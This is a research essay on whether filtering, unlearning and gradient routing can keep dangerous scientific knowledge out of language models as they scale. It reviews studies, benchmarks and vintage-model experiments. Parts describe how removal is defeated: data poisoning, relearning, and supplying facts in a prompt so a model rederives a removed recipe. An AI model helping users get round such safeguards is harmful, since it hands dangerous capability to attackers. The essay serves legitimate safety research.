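One argument that larger networks make targeted removal easier is that they have more room to represent subjects separately. A network represents the text it is reading as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in a space with one dimension per number. If two subjects use directions at right angles, a developer can change one without affecting the other. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. That is about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions and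 half as much in 4,096, so a wider network should have less accidental overlap.

But virology and vaccine research don't overlap by accident. They share cell biology and immunology. Suppose each subject's direction combines a shared part $s$ with a random part of its own, $a$ or $b$:

$$u = c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;a, \qquad v = c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;b$$

The overlap between $u$ and $v$ is then about $c^2$, plus or minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $c^2$ is 0.5, the overlap stays near 0.5 however wide the network is. Real networks are messier, but extra width should still reduce only the entanglement caused by crowding, not the entanglement caused by shared content.

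The pessimistic argument is that larger models learn more from each document that a filter misses. They may also connect subjects more closely by applying the same general principles across them, and a developer can't delete a principle from only one subject. Shilov and colleagues cite experiments on data poisoning, where the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If dangerous knowledge works the same way, a developer whose dataset grows tenfold must cut the filter's miss rate tenfold. However, poisoners write their documents to plant one particular behaviour, and learning virology takes much more.

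### How much separation matters

Unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to the subject it targets. *PreUnlearn* (2026) grouped test material by its distance from the forget set and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For every model and method, the damage shrank with distance. In a 7-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent multiplied perplexity on the nearest material by 12.85, while gentler methods multiplied it by 1.05 to 1.65. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically for simple statistical models. To reduce the damage, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) proposes rehearsing the nearest retained examples more often during unlearning.

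Distance here means distance inside the network, so the same two subjects could be close together in one model and far apart in another. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used such differences to test whether separation itself reduces the damage. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles. They separated biology from other subjects more in some models than in others, using a training method from Shilov and colleagues that pushes biology into its own weights. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage when loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

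Two of the methods, a form of gradient ascent and RMU, did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the most separated models as in the ordinary model. With the third, the damage was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped. The researchers also looked at medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods did nothing to protect. In these subjects, gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage to the most separated models, but RMU showed no clear pattern, perhaps because it did so little damage.

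Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed other things besides the separation. But they used the same data and unlearning methods throughout, so their results are good evidence for half of the optimistic argument. They could not test the other half, that larger networks separate subjects better without special training, because all six models were the same size.

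### The same method at several sizes

In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) taught Qwen2.5 models of several sizes a set of invented biographies, then used two methods to make them unlearn a tenth of the set. Before unlearning, the larger models had memorised more. Scores for reproducing the original answers grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.269, and scores on reworded questions to the power 0.111. Ten times as many parameters would raise the first score by 86% and the second by 29%, until the scores approach their maximum.

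Di Gennaro and colleagues found that after unlearning, models of every size remembered about equally little of the forget set, even though the larger ones had more to forget. The larger models were also more useful on everything else, but they would probably have scored higher anyway, and Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report how much usefulness each model lost. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself before unlearning.

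Other comparisons are less encouraging about the forgetting:

- *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applied one method to models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. General usefulness held steady at every size, but the larger models retained more of the unwanted information.
- *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) compared 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of a model that handles images as well as text. The larger version kept its general abilities better, but unlearning people's identities worked less well in it.
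- *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that gradient ascent suppressed the targeted answers more effectively in larger models, while more of the underlying biographical information survived. A developer who tested only the targeted questions would wrongly conclude that larger models forget better.

The explanation offered for the 13-billion-parameter model is that a larger network stores the same information in more than one place. Spare capacity could then make removal harder, because deleting one copy of a fact leaves the others.

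A larger network therefore seems to make it easier to preserve the knowledge a developer wants to keep, but not to erase the knowledge they want to remove. I would be cautious about applying this to dangerous science, since these tests mostly concern facts about individual people, which are closely related to few other facts.

### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Gradient routing lets the developer decide before training where in the network the knowledge will go, so nobody has to find it afterwards. After each prediction, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would reduce the loss. Ordinary training uses the gradient to update every weight, while gradient routing updates only some, depending on the text.

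Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia as follows:

1. They reserved a small part of every layer: one of its 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that then process each word.
2. When an article's label was biology, the whole network made the prediction, but the researchers set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved part.
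3. For a random tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero during the prediction, so the rest of the network had to manage without them.
4. They trained on all remaining articles in the ordinary way.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The deletion seems to remove the knowledge rather than hide it. Restoring biology knowledge to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU.

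Roland and colleagues add modules instead of reserving existing weights. In each layer, a large core $E_0$ and four small modules $E_1$ to $E_4$ process the same input $h$, and the layer adds up their outputs:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_0(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i\,E_i(h)$$

Each $m_i$ is 1 when module $i$ is on and 0 when it is off. Training on nuclear physics text turns on the nuclear module and always updates it. In the main experiment, training on general text also turns on a random module a fifth of the time, which teaches the core to work with or without one. A developer can later turn off any combination of the four modules, so one training run yields 16 models.

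The developer must also choose how often text on a sensitive subject updates the shared weights. Roland and colleagues varied this frequency in small models trained on children's stories, using story topics in place of sensitive subjects. The table gives compute ratios, where 1 is the unfiltered twin's level.

| Topic text that also updates shared weights | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
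|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Sharing weights raises every number, including the two that should be low. The model learns a topic better when it can use the shared weights, but what it learns in them remains after the module is removed.

Shilov and colleagues found the same trade-off. Before they deleted the reserved weights, their model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. A looser version, with more reserved weights and some weights that all text could update, raised this to 70%. But after deletion, the looser version still knew as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute, compared with 1% for the first version.

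### When labels are missing

Gradient routing handles missed documents better than filtering does because much of what the model learns from them is stored in the reserved weights, even though these documents can update any weight. Cloud and colleagues called this *absorption*. It likely happens because training on labelled text has already made the reserved weights useful for predicting text on the subject. The model then relies heavily on those weights when it predicts a new passage on the subject, and training mostly adjusts the weights that the prediction relied on.

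Shilov and colleagues looked for this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They gave the trained model new stories without masking anything and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. In the reserved weights, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients than English ones did. In the other weights, English stories produced only slightly larger gradients than Spanish ones. That difference is too small to fully explain why so little Spanish was stored there, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the changes also matters.

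Roland and colleagues tested the practical benefit by discarding half the labels when training 400-million-parameter models. The filtered model was trained on unlabelled text as if it were general text, so it learned from half the material that filtering was meant to remove. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. The modular model used and updated all its modules on unlabelled text, and its ratio was 0.60 once they were switched off. It did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 against the filtered model's 0.99. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the modular model's advantage but haven't tested that directly.

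A ratio of 0.60 is still high, and the missing labels were spread evenly over the data. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a farming manual with one dangerous paragraph, and reserved weights may absorb those least.

### Whether larger models leak less

To measure how much gets past the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues define

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{forget-domain tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled forget-domain tokens the model read}}$$

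Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. In one run, a model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up knowing only as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000, so its leakage was 0.007.

Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The trend is more impressive because the reserved part was the same size in every model, so it made up a smaller share of the larger ones.

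More knowledge can get through to a larger model even when its leakage is lower, because larger models are also trained on more text. Suppose one model is trained on 10 million unlabelled tokens with a leakage of 0.04, and another, eight times larger, is trained on 80 million with a leakage of 0.01. The first learns as much as it would from 400,000 ordinary tokens, and the second as much as from 800,000. The larger model may also learn more from each token. The total falls only if leakage shrinks faster than the training data grows.

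### Making do with a weak classifier

Additional labelling errors weaken filtering most when the labels are still mostly accurate. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on data filtered using the altered labels. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A small increase above that level sharply reduced the compute slowdown, but once there were many errors, adding more had less effect.

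A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, so that it removes text even slightly likely to be dangerous. This removes nearly all the dangerous text, along with a lot of harmless text. If the model is large enough and trains for long enough, it can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, those trained on more aggressively filtered text came closer to the ideal of knowing little about medicine but a lot about other subjects.

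In this respect, the ability of larger models to learn from less text helps the developer. However, aggressive filtering made models of a given size worse at everything. The evidence is also indirect, because Rathi and Radford lowered the threshold of their best classifier rather than using a bad one. A bad classifier may rate some dangerous text as almost certainly safe, and a lower threshold won't catch that text.

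Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues use to filter out dangerous biology catches 98% of the documents it should, but only 44% of the documents it flags are about that subject. More than half of what it would remove is therefore harmless, and much of that is presumably neighbouring biology.

### When the dangerous subject is mostly useful science

Spanish and English stories share few words, and Lisp has little to do with virology, so each pair is much easier to separate than the knowledge behind a biological weapon and the knowledge behind a vaccine. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to this harder problem because biology overlaps with medicine, chemistry and earth science. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed those three neighbouring subjects. The table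 shows how much of the unfiltered model's training compute would be needed to match each model.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Broad filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Reserved weights | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on other subjects because they spent the saved compute on more text about them.

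Reserved weights removed the most biology and did less damage to the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter, but much more than the narrow one. Some of that extra damage is probably the loss of biology that the narrow filter left in medical articles. A doctor might well call that material medicine, and better labels wouldn't settle which it is, because a paragraph on the immune system belongs to both subjects. Even the narrow filter set the model back by 7% in the neighbouring sciences, since reading about biology helps a model learn medicine. Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter would do more damage.

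Filtering smaller pieces of text helps up to a point. In Rathi and Radford's 521-million-parameter models, filtering tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering documents did, with less harm to knowledge of biology. But their classifier identifies text about a subject, while a developer wants to remove the text that gives a model a dangerous ability, and the two don't always coincide. Roland and colleagues list entanglement first among the limitations of their method, and say that where the overlap is large, clean separation may be impossible by any method.

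The experiments at different sizes don't show whether larger networks would help here. The leakage results come from two languages. Roland and colleagues' scaling series measured side effects on general text and virology, but not on the subjects most closely related to those they removed. If the simple geometry above is roughly right, a larger network would reduce the crowding but not the amount of shared content.

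That shared content matters for the forecast because a reasoning model would work from it. Suppose a dangerous task requires 100 pieces of knowledge, 90 of which also appear in ordinary medical textbooks. A developer who wants the model to stay useful in medicine can remove only the other ten. If those ten are measurements or laboratory skills, removing them may still stop a strong reasoner. But if they follow from the 90, a method that preserves more of the neighbouring science also leaves the model more material for rederiving them.

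## How well stronger models fill gaps from supplied text and tools

A model that can't infer a missing fact can still use it if someone pastes it into the prompt or a search tool returns it. For arbitrary facts, such as catalogue numbers, this is the only way to fill the gap without retraining. Developers choose the training data but have much less control over the text a model receives afterwards, and the forecast assumes that stronger models use that text better.

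### Why removal doesn't reach the prompt

A language model's predictions depend on both its weights $\theta$ and the text so far, $x$:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid x;\, \theta)$$

Filtering and unlearning change the model's weights $\theta$ but not the input $x$, which the user chooses. A developer can't simply weaken the model's ability to use $x$, because the model needs that ability to summarise a new contract or repair a program it has never seen.

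Shumailov and colleagues built a general argument on this. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the same model after unlearning, and $q$ a question about the removed subject. They argue that a user can find some context $c$ for which

$$\hat M(c + q) \approx M(q)$$

They call this *ununlearning*. It works, as in their tiger example, because the model keeps the basic facts and concepts, which they call axioms. In another example, a developer removes every mention of the word "bomb", but a user describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model derives a recipe from the chemistry it still knows. This case mixes supplied text with rederivation, since the model works out much of the recipe itself. A model that had never seen the removed text could do the same, so better unlearning would not prevent it.

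Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen a model's inputs and outputs. They expect screening to be imperfect, because whether a passage is dangerous can depend on its context. A refusal can also help a malicious user by confirming which recipes are worth pursuing.

Shumailov and colleagues offer no experiments to support their argument, which requires that the model still contain the axioms and be good at learning from a prompt. They limit their conclusion to models with strong in-context learning, and concede that a description alone isn't enough for some tasks. The forecast is, in effect, that each generation of models will be better at learning from a prompt.

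### Finding, understanding and applying

A document on a removed subject helps a model only if somebody finds it and the model understands it and then applies it, often over many steps. *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark that combines text and images, similarly separates locating evidence in the supplied material, applying new information, and learning new knowledge, so researchers can tell whether a model missed the evidence or misused it.

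Suppose a model finds the right document with probability $f$, understands it with probability $u$, and applies it correctly at each of $n$ steps with probability $a$. If these are all independent, it completes the task with probability

$$f\,u\,a^{n}$$

With all three probabilities at 0.9 and 20 steps, the model succeeds about 10% of the time. Perfect searching would raise that to only 11%, whereas increasing $a$ to 0.97 would raise it to 44%. For long tasks, the forecast depends mostly on whether stronger models apply what they read more reliably. The model's search ability also matters less when the user can do the searching.

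### What filtered models did with the missing documents

O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models some of the text that filtering had kept from them. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the documents they used to define the forget domain, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The models answered each question once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt.

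With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. The researchers' chart shows average accuracy over all the questions, so we can't tell from it whether the gap closed more on some kinds of question than on others. But the questions were all much alike, in that the passage contained the answer and a non-expert could pick it out. The test therefore shows that filtered models can look things up in a short text, but not whether they could use a paper to plan an experiment or work out why one had failed.

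It also can't show a trend, because all the models were the same size. They were weak and had no training in following instructions, yet they could already do this. Stronger models have little room to improve on a task this easy, so any advantage that grows with model strength would have to appear in harder uses of the text.

Some changes to the weights do affect how a model uses its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models were less able to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing of related text as well as its recall. That protection failed once the researchers also retrained the models on the subject. Circuit breaking might therefore be useful where the developer keeps the weights private, but a model that can't process virology papers is of little use to a virologist.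 O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could instead use filtering alone, which leaves the model able to use supplied text, and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

### Learning a language from one book

To test whether a model can learn from supplied text, researchers need material it was not trained on. The Machine Translation from One Book benchmark uses Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives a grammar textbook, a bilingual word list and some paired sentences, and must translate to and from Kalamang. *SIEVE* (2026) reports about 375 sentence pairs.

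The test resembles perfectly removing a model's knowledge of a subject whose facts are arbitrary. Nobody can deduce the Kalamang word for "canoe" from the rest of linguistics, so a model that produces it has almost certainly taken it from the supplied material.

At first, the book was too long for some models. A selection of its most important chapters runs to about 100,000 tokens, and adding the word list and sentences put it over the Llama 3 models' limit. Frontier models now accept about a million tokens, so they can fit a single book.

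### Applying unfamiliar rules and procedures

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of new material. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents, spending about 20 hours on each set and its tasks. They invented content (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real facts and definitions, or drew on obscure and very recent work. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks, so it had to learn from the text to do better.

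With the documents, ten frontier reasoning models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. These scores understate how much the models got right, because solving a task required meeting all of its criteria, and tasks had 16.6 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent and equally difficult, GPT-5.1 would reach its score by meeting about 92% of them ($0.92^{16.6} \approx 0.25$). Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, in which case the true share of criteria met is lower. Still, under the same assumptions, a model that improved from meeting 92% of the criteria to 97% would solve about 60% of the tasks. Small improvements in reliability could therefore look like a sudden, large improvement in learning from documents.

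Results varied widely by type of task. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying explicit laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most solved fewer than 15% of the tasks that involved a new mathematical system. When the documents held experimental data or a simulation and the models had to discover the pattern themselves, they solved an average of 11.8%. A finished procedure thus gives a model more usable help than the measurements behind it.

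Dou and colleagues also classified the errors. Among failed answers, 55% of GPT-5.1's and 66% of the two weakest models' overlooked something relevant in the documents, with the other models in between. For every model, 60% to 66% of failed answers misapplied the documents. Better models failed less often, so they misapplied the documents less often overall, but they had improved more at noticing relevant passages than at using them.

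More reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 23.7% at high effort, while GPT-5.2 did no better, or even did worse, with more reasoning on several types of task. GPT-5.2 also scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1 overall. It failed to follow chains of cause and effect through long documents, and it broke rules that the documents stated explicitly.

### Change from one model generation to the next

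The models in that comparison are now several releases old, and other tests show faster progress. *Context-Bench*, run by the AI company Letta, tests whether an agent can find information in a collection of files and reason about it. The Chinese evaluation SuperCLUE scores models on very long inputs and on following instructions exactly. The technology outlet 快科技 reported SuperCLUE's November results for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Tencent's Hy4 in *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026).

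| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using information in files (Letta) | Claude Opus 4.5: 59% | Claude Opus 4.6: 77% |
| Very long inputs (快科技) | Previous Qwen model: 44.4 | Qwen4-Max: 77.8 |
| Very long inputs (快科技) | Hy4-Preview: 47.9 | Hy4: 88.9 |
| Following instructions exactly (快科技) | Hy4-Preview: 31.0 | Hy4: 50.0 |
| Learning from new documents (Dou and colleagues) | GPT-5.1: 23.7% | GPT-5.2: 18.1% |

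Stronger models improve most at finding and keeping track of information. GPT-5.2, for example, tied for first place in Letta's test, with 83%, but did worse than its predecessor at learning from new documents. The two tests' scales aren't comparable, and a model can sometimes do well on a long input without learning anything new from it.

Size seems to matter less than generation, at least among models that are already strong. On Letta's test, the smaller and cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 80%, against 72% for Gemini 3 Pro. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures whether systems carry knowledge over from earlier tasks in a sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.196 on it and the newer, more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.183, a difference too small to favour either. These results give little reason to expect that enlarging a model, with no other improvement, would make it read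 better.

The best recent evidence on long tasks comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which tests models on a fairly obscure board game and gives them the full rulebook and a glossary. A player can complete up to 21 objectives in the tested section, and an experienced human needs two to four hours to play through it once. A model normally plays ten times, taking notes, and its score is the better of the last two attempts.

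When the board game benchmark launched on July 1, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that models learned from experience, and the models scored far below expert humans. By late September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models scored above the median human participant on average, and some attempts matched the best participant. The human comparison is based on only 13 people who completed the study.

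Part of Astra's jump came from a single card that lets a player avoid much of the game's planning. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning. The result is still relevant to removed knowledge because a stronger model got far more out of the same material. Earlier models had access to the card and had even played it, but none had worked out how to exploit it fully.

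Models also became better at learning from their own notes. In July, they gained no measurable benefit from playing ten times instead of two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other frontier models gained two or three.

Tools that give feedback add to this. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) let agents work on 134 realistic tasks for 12 hours and fitted each model's average score after $t$ hours to the curve

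$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the score the model approaches and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there. The fitted values are 0.52 and 1.2 hours for GPT-5.4, and 0.60 and 0.9 hours for GPT-5.5. By these curves, GPT-5.5 needs only about three hours to reach the score that GPT-5.4 reaches in twelve. Nobody had removed any knowledge from these agents, but a model that can test what it has read will recover from more of its misreadings.

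### Whether a model needs background knowledge to read

Virology papers are written for readers who already know virology. If a filter has removed the whole subject, the model might be able to quote a paper but not use it, much as the physics undergraduates described earlier had learned the laws but often didn't see which one applied to a problem.

In Shumailov and colleagues' bomb example, the user succeeds only if the model retains enough chemistry. Prior knowledge of the game also helped in the baseball studies, even when everyone received the same information.

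In Dou and colleagues' legal tasks, models did much better at applying written regulations than at advising clients, with a gap of more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max. Advising clients requires professional judgment about which facts and principles matter, which a document containing new law may not provide.

The strongest evidence against a need for specialist background is that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models successfully used the abstracts to answer questions. Those models had lost the specialised material but kept ordinary biology, which was apparently enough. But the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could answer with the abstract. Specialist background hardly matters for such questions, so the test could not have revealed a need for it.

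Other results suggest that a lack of background knowledge isn't the main difficulty. Frontier models know a great deal of mathematics, yet most failed more than 85% of the tasks about new mathematical systems. Prior knowledge can even interfere. Some of Dou and colleagues' documents deliberately contradict real history or science, and a model must follow the document instead of what it learned in training. A filtered model has less learned knowledge that could conflict with the documents, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

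A user can also supply the background along with the paper, but only as much as fits in the prompt. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining average about 6,200 tokens each, so a million-token prompt has room for about 160 of them, or less than 1%. Choosing the right ones takes some knowledge of the subject. Filling the prompt can also hurt performance, since every model whose results Dou and colleagues broke down by length did worse on longer inputs. An agent can instead read documents one after another and keep notes, the skill that improved between July and October in Epoch AI's tests.

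No published experiment appears to measure directly how much background knowledge a model needs to make use of supplied text. Such an experiment would give the same papers to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, ask questions that require using the papers and not just quoting them, and repeat this with stronger models. As the models get stronger, the gap between the two should shrink if reasoning and reading replace background knowledge, and grow if background knowledge multiplies what a model gets from a text. Showing vintage models a few examples of Python, a programming language invented long after their training text ends, is a rough version of this test.

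A filtered model helps an attacker more when the text they find takes background knowledge to use. If a novice can't follow a technical paper, a model with general scientific knowledge can explain it, adapt it and correct the novice's mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find dangerous text with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model adds little. That is convincing when the model only looks up an answer, but less so when the reader needs help using the text. As models get better at applying what they read, they add more to text that anyone could already find.

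## What models trained only on old texts can work out

A model trained only on texts from 1930 or earlier shouldn't have seen Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. If it describes such a machine anyway, either it worked out the idea or a later document slipped into its training data. Models trained only on old texts, called vintage models, are well suited to testing rederivation because researchers can check their answers against what people discovered after the cutoff date.

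In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the talk that gave these models their name, Owain Evans suggested asking a model trained on text up to 1989 to reinvent ideas such as the web and blockchains. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, popularized a harder version. In a conversation transcribed in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), he proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought a model that could do this was still a few years away.

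Much of what Einstein used to develop general relativity was in print by 1911. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and his first ideas about gravity and acceleration in 1907. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have this material, so the test would mostly measure reasoning.

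A modern model can't take the test, because it already knows the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling it to pretend otherwise doesn't reliably work. Disguising the question can fail too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when everything was named and 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the names were disguised. But even with disguised names, it chose correctly between Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory in all 12 trials, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the variables are called.

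### Learning Python from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin with the same design and amount of computation on modern web pages.

In one test, they checked whether vintage models could learn Python, which dates from 1991. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. Each gives the start of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The vintage models had never read about digital computers, so the prompt also included a few randomly chosen complete functions to show them how Python works. Each model attempted every problem 100 times, and its score was the share of problems it solved at least once.

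This is a generous measure. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

That comes to about 10% if $p$ is one in a thousand, and 63% if $p$ is one in a hundred. The measure also assumes someone can pick out the correct attempt, which is easy here because the problems come with tests.

Levine and colleagues ran the test on pairs of vintage and modern models, over roughly a thousandfold range of training compute. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. The scores are plotted rather than listed for each size, but the chart's scale ends at 25%, so even the modern models failed most of the problems.

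Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. The most impressive one undid a cipher. The prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that reverses it. If $x$ is the letter's position, counting from 0, the two functions are

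$$x \to (x+5) \bmod 26 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x \to (x-5) \bmod 26$$

The model copied the first function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may well be right, since people wrote plenty about ciphers and arithmetic before 1931. But a model that copied the example with small random changes might also produce the minus sign at least once in 100 attempts.

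This test is closer to in-context learning than to rederivation. Much of Python is convention that nobody could deduce from the text of 1930, so the vintage model had to learn it from the examples. The model contributed only the logic, and so far very little of that. The weak form of the forecast requires only that slow improvement continue. The strong form requires the vintage models to catch up with their twins, and Levine and colleagues report no sign of that.

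Some of the gap may come from poor text rather than missing knowledge. Everything from before 1931 had to be scanned, and conventional software makes many mistakes when it turns scans into text. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. If we read that figure as a loss of compute, bad scans reduce a cleaned-up model's effective compute by less than a factor of two, which seems too little to explain a large gap in a test that covers a thousandfold range. The twin probably benefited most from the code on the web.

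That advantage nearly disappeared when ricdomolm trained both models to program for *talkie-1930-coder*, a model published on the sharing site Hugging Face. Both trained on the same 100,000 records of AI agents working on software. On a test of 446 problems from real software projects, the vintage model then solved 4.48% on average and the twin solved 5.75%, or about 20 problems against 26. The vintage model's results ranged from 16 to 23 problems across five runs.

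This was relearning, because the model received a lot of text on the missing subject. The result suggests that about 90 years of missing technical history matter little once a model has enough examples of the task. However, both models failed about 95% of the problems, and a difference between them might appear only on problems that neither could solve.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a much larger model, at the level of GPT-3, in summer 2026, but they do not appear to have done so. The team's list of models, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, contained only 13-billion-parameter versions, and in September Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

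### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla attempted something closer to Hassabis's test, with a smaller model and an earlier cutoff. His project, Machina Mirabilis, produced GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), a paper about AI in theoretical physics, cites the project as a recent attempt at the test. In the paper's version of the test, the model receives only pre-relativity observations and consistency requirements for a theory, and has to invent principles similar to Einstein's.

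Hla's description of one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists four stages of training:

1. He pretrained the model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900.
2. He continued pretraining on physics texts.
3. He fine-tuned it on example answers about physics.
4. He used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, to train it on experimental results that contradict the physics of 1900.

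Those results included the photoelectric effect, the spectrum of light from hot objects, and radioactive decay. The model had to reason about why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain them.

The photoelectric effect shows how much such a prompt can give away. Light shining on a metal can knock electrons out of it. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact brighter light releases more electrons, but the energy of each one depends on the light's frequency $\nu$. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size $h\nu$, where $h$ is a constant. An electron that uses energy $\phi$ to escape the metal then leaves with at most

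$$E_{\max} = h\nu - \phi$$

A model with a cutoff of 1900 can't deduce that the brightness of light has no effect on the energy of the electrons it ejects from metal, because Philipp Lenard reported this only in 1902. The prompt has to supply the result, but presenting it as a contradiction also reveals which puzzle matters and that the existing theory is at fault. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results, most of which didn't require a new theory of light, so choosing the right one was part of the discovery.

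Explaining why the old theory fails is also easier than replacing it. A model might suggest that light's energy comes in lumps, a real step towards quantum theory, without working out the formula. General relativity would be harder still for GPT-1900, because its cutoff means it would first have to come up with special relativity.

This version of the model scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test. That is partial success at most, and it's hard to say how much, because the description gives no scale and no score from before the reinforcement learning. The 0.58 is also the highest score from any training step, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate a model's ability. Hla considers a later version, v11, the best.

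The rewards could also leak modern knowledge. Whoever designs them knows which theory turned out to be right, and hundreds of rounds of reward could push a model towards modern-sounding answers it would never have reached on its own. If a system like this ever produces relativity, researchers would have to show that the idea didn't come from the rewards.

### Later text in old collections

Levine and colleagues call vintage models free of contamination by construction, but they found that later information had leaked into their own. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can occur because modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books, and library records sometimes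 carry the wrong date.

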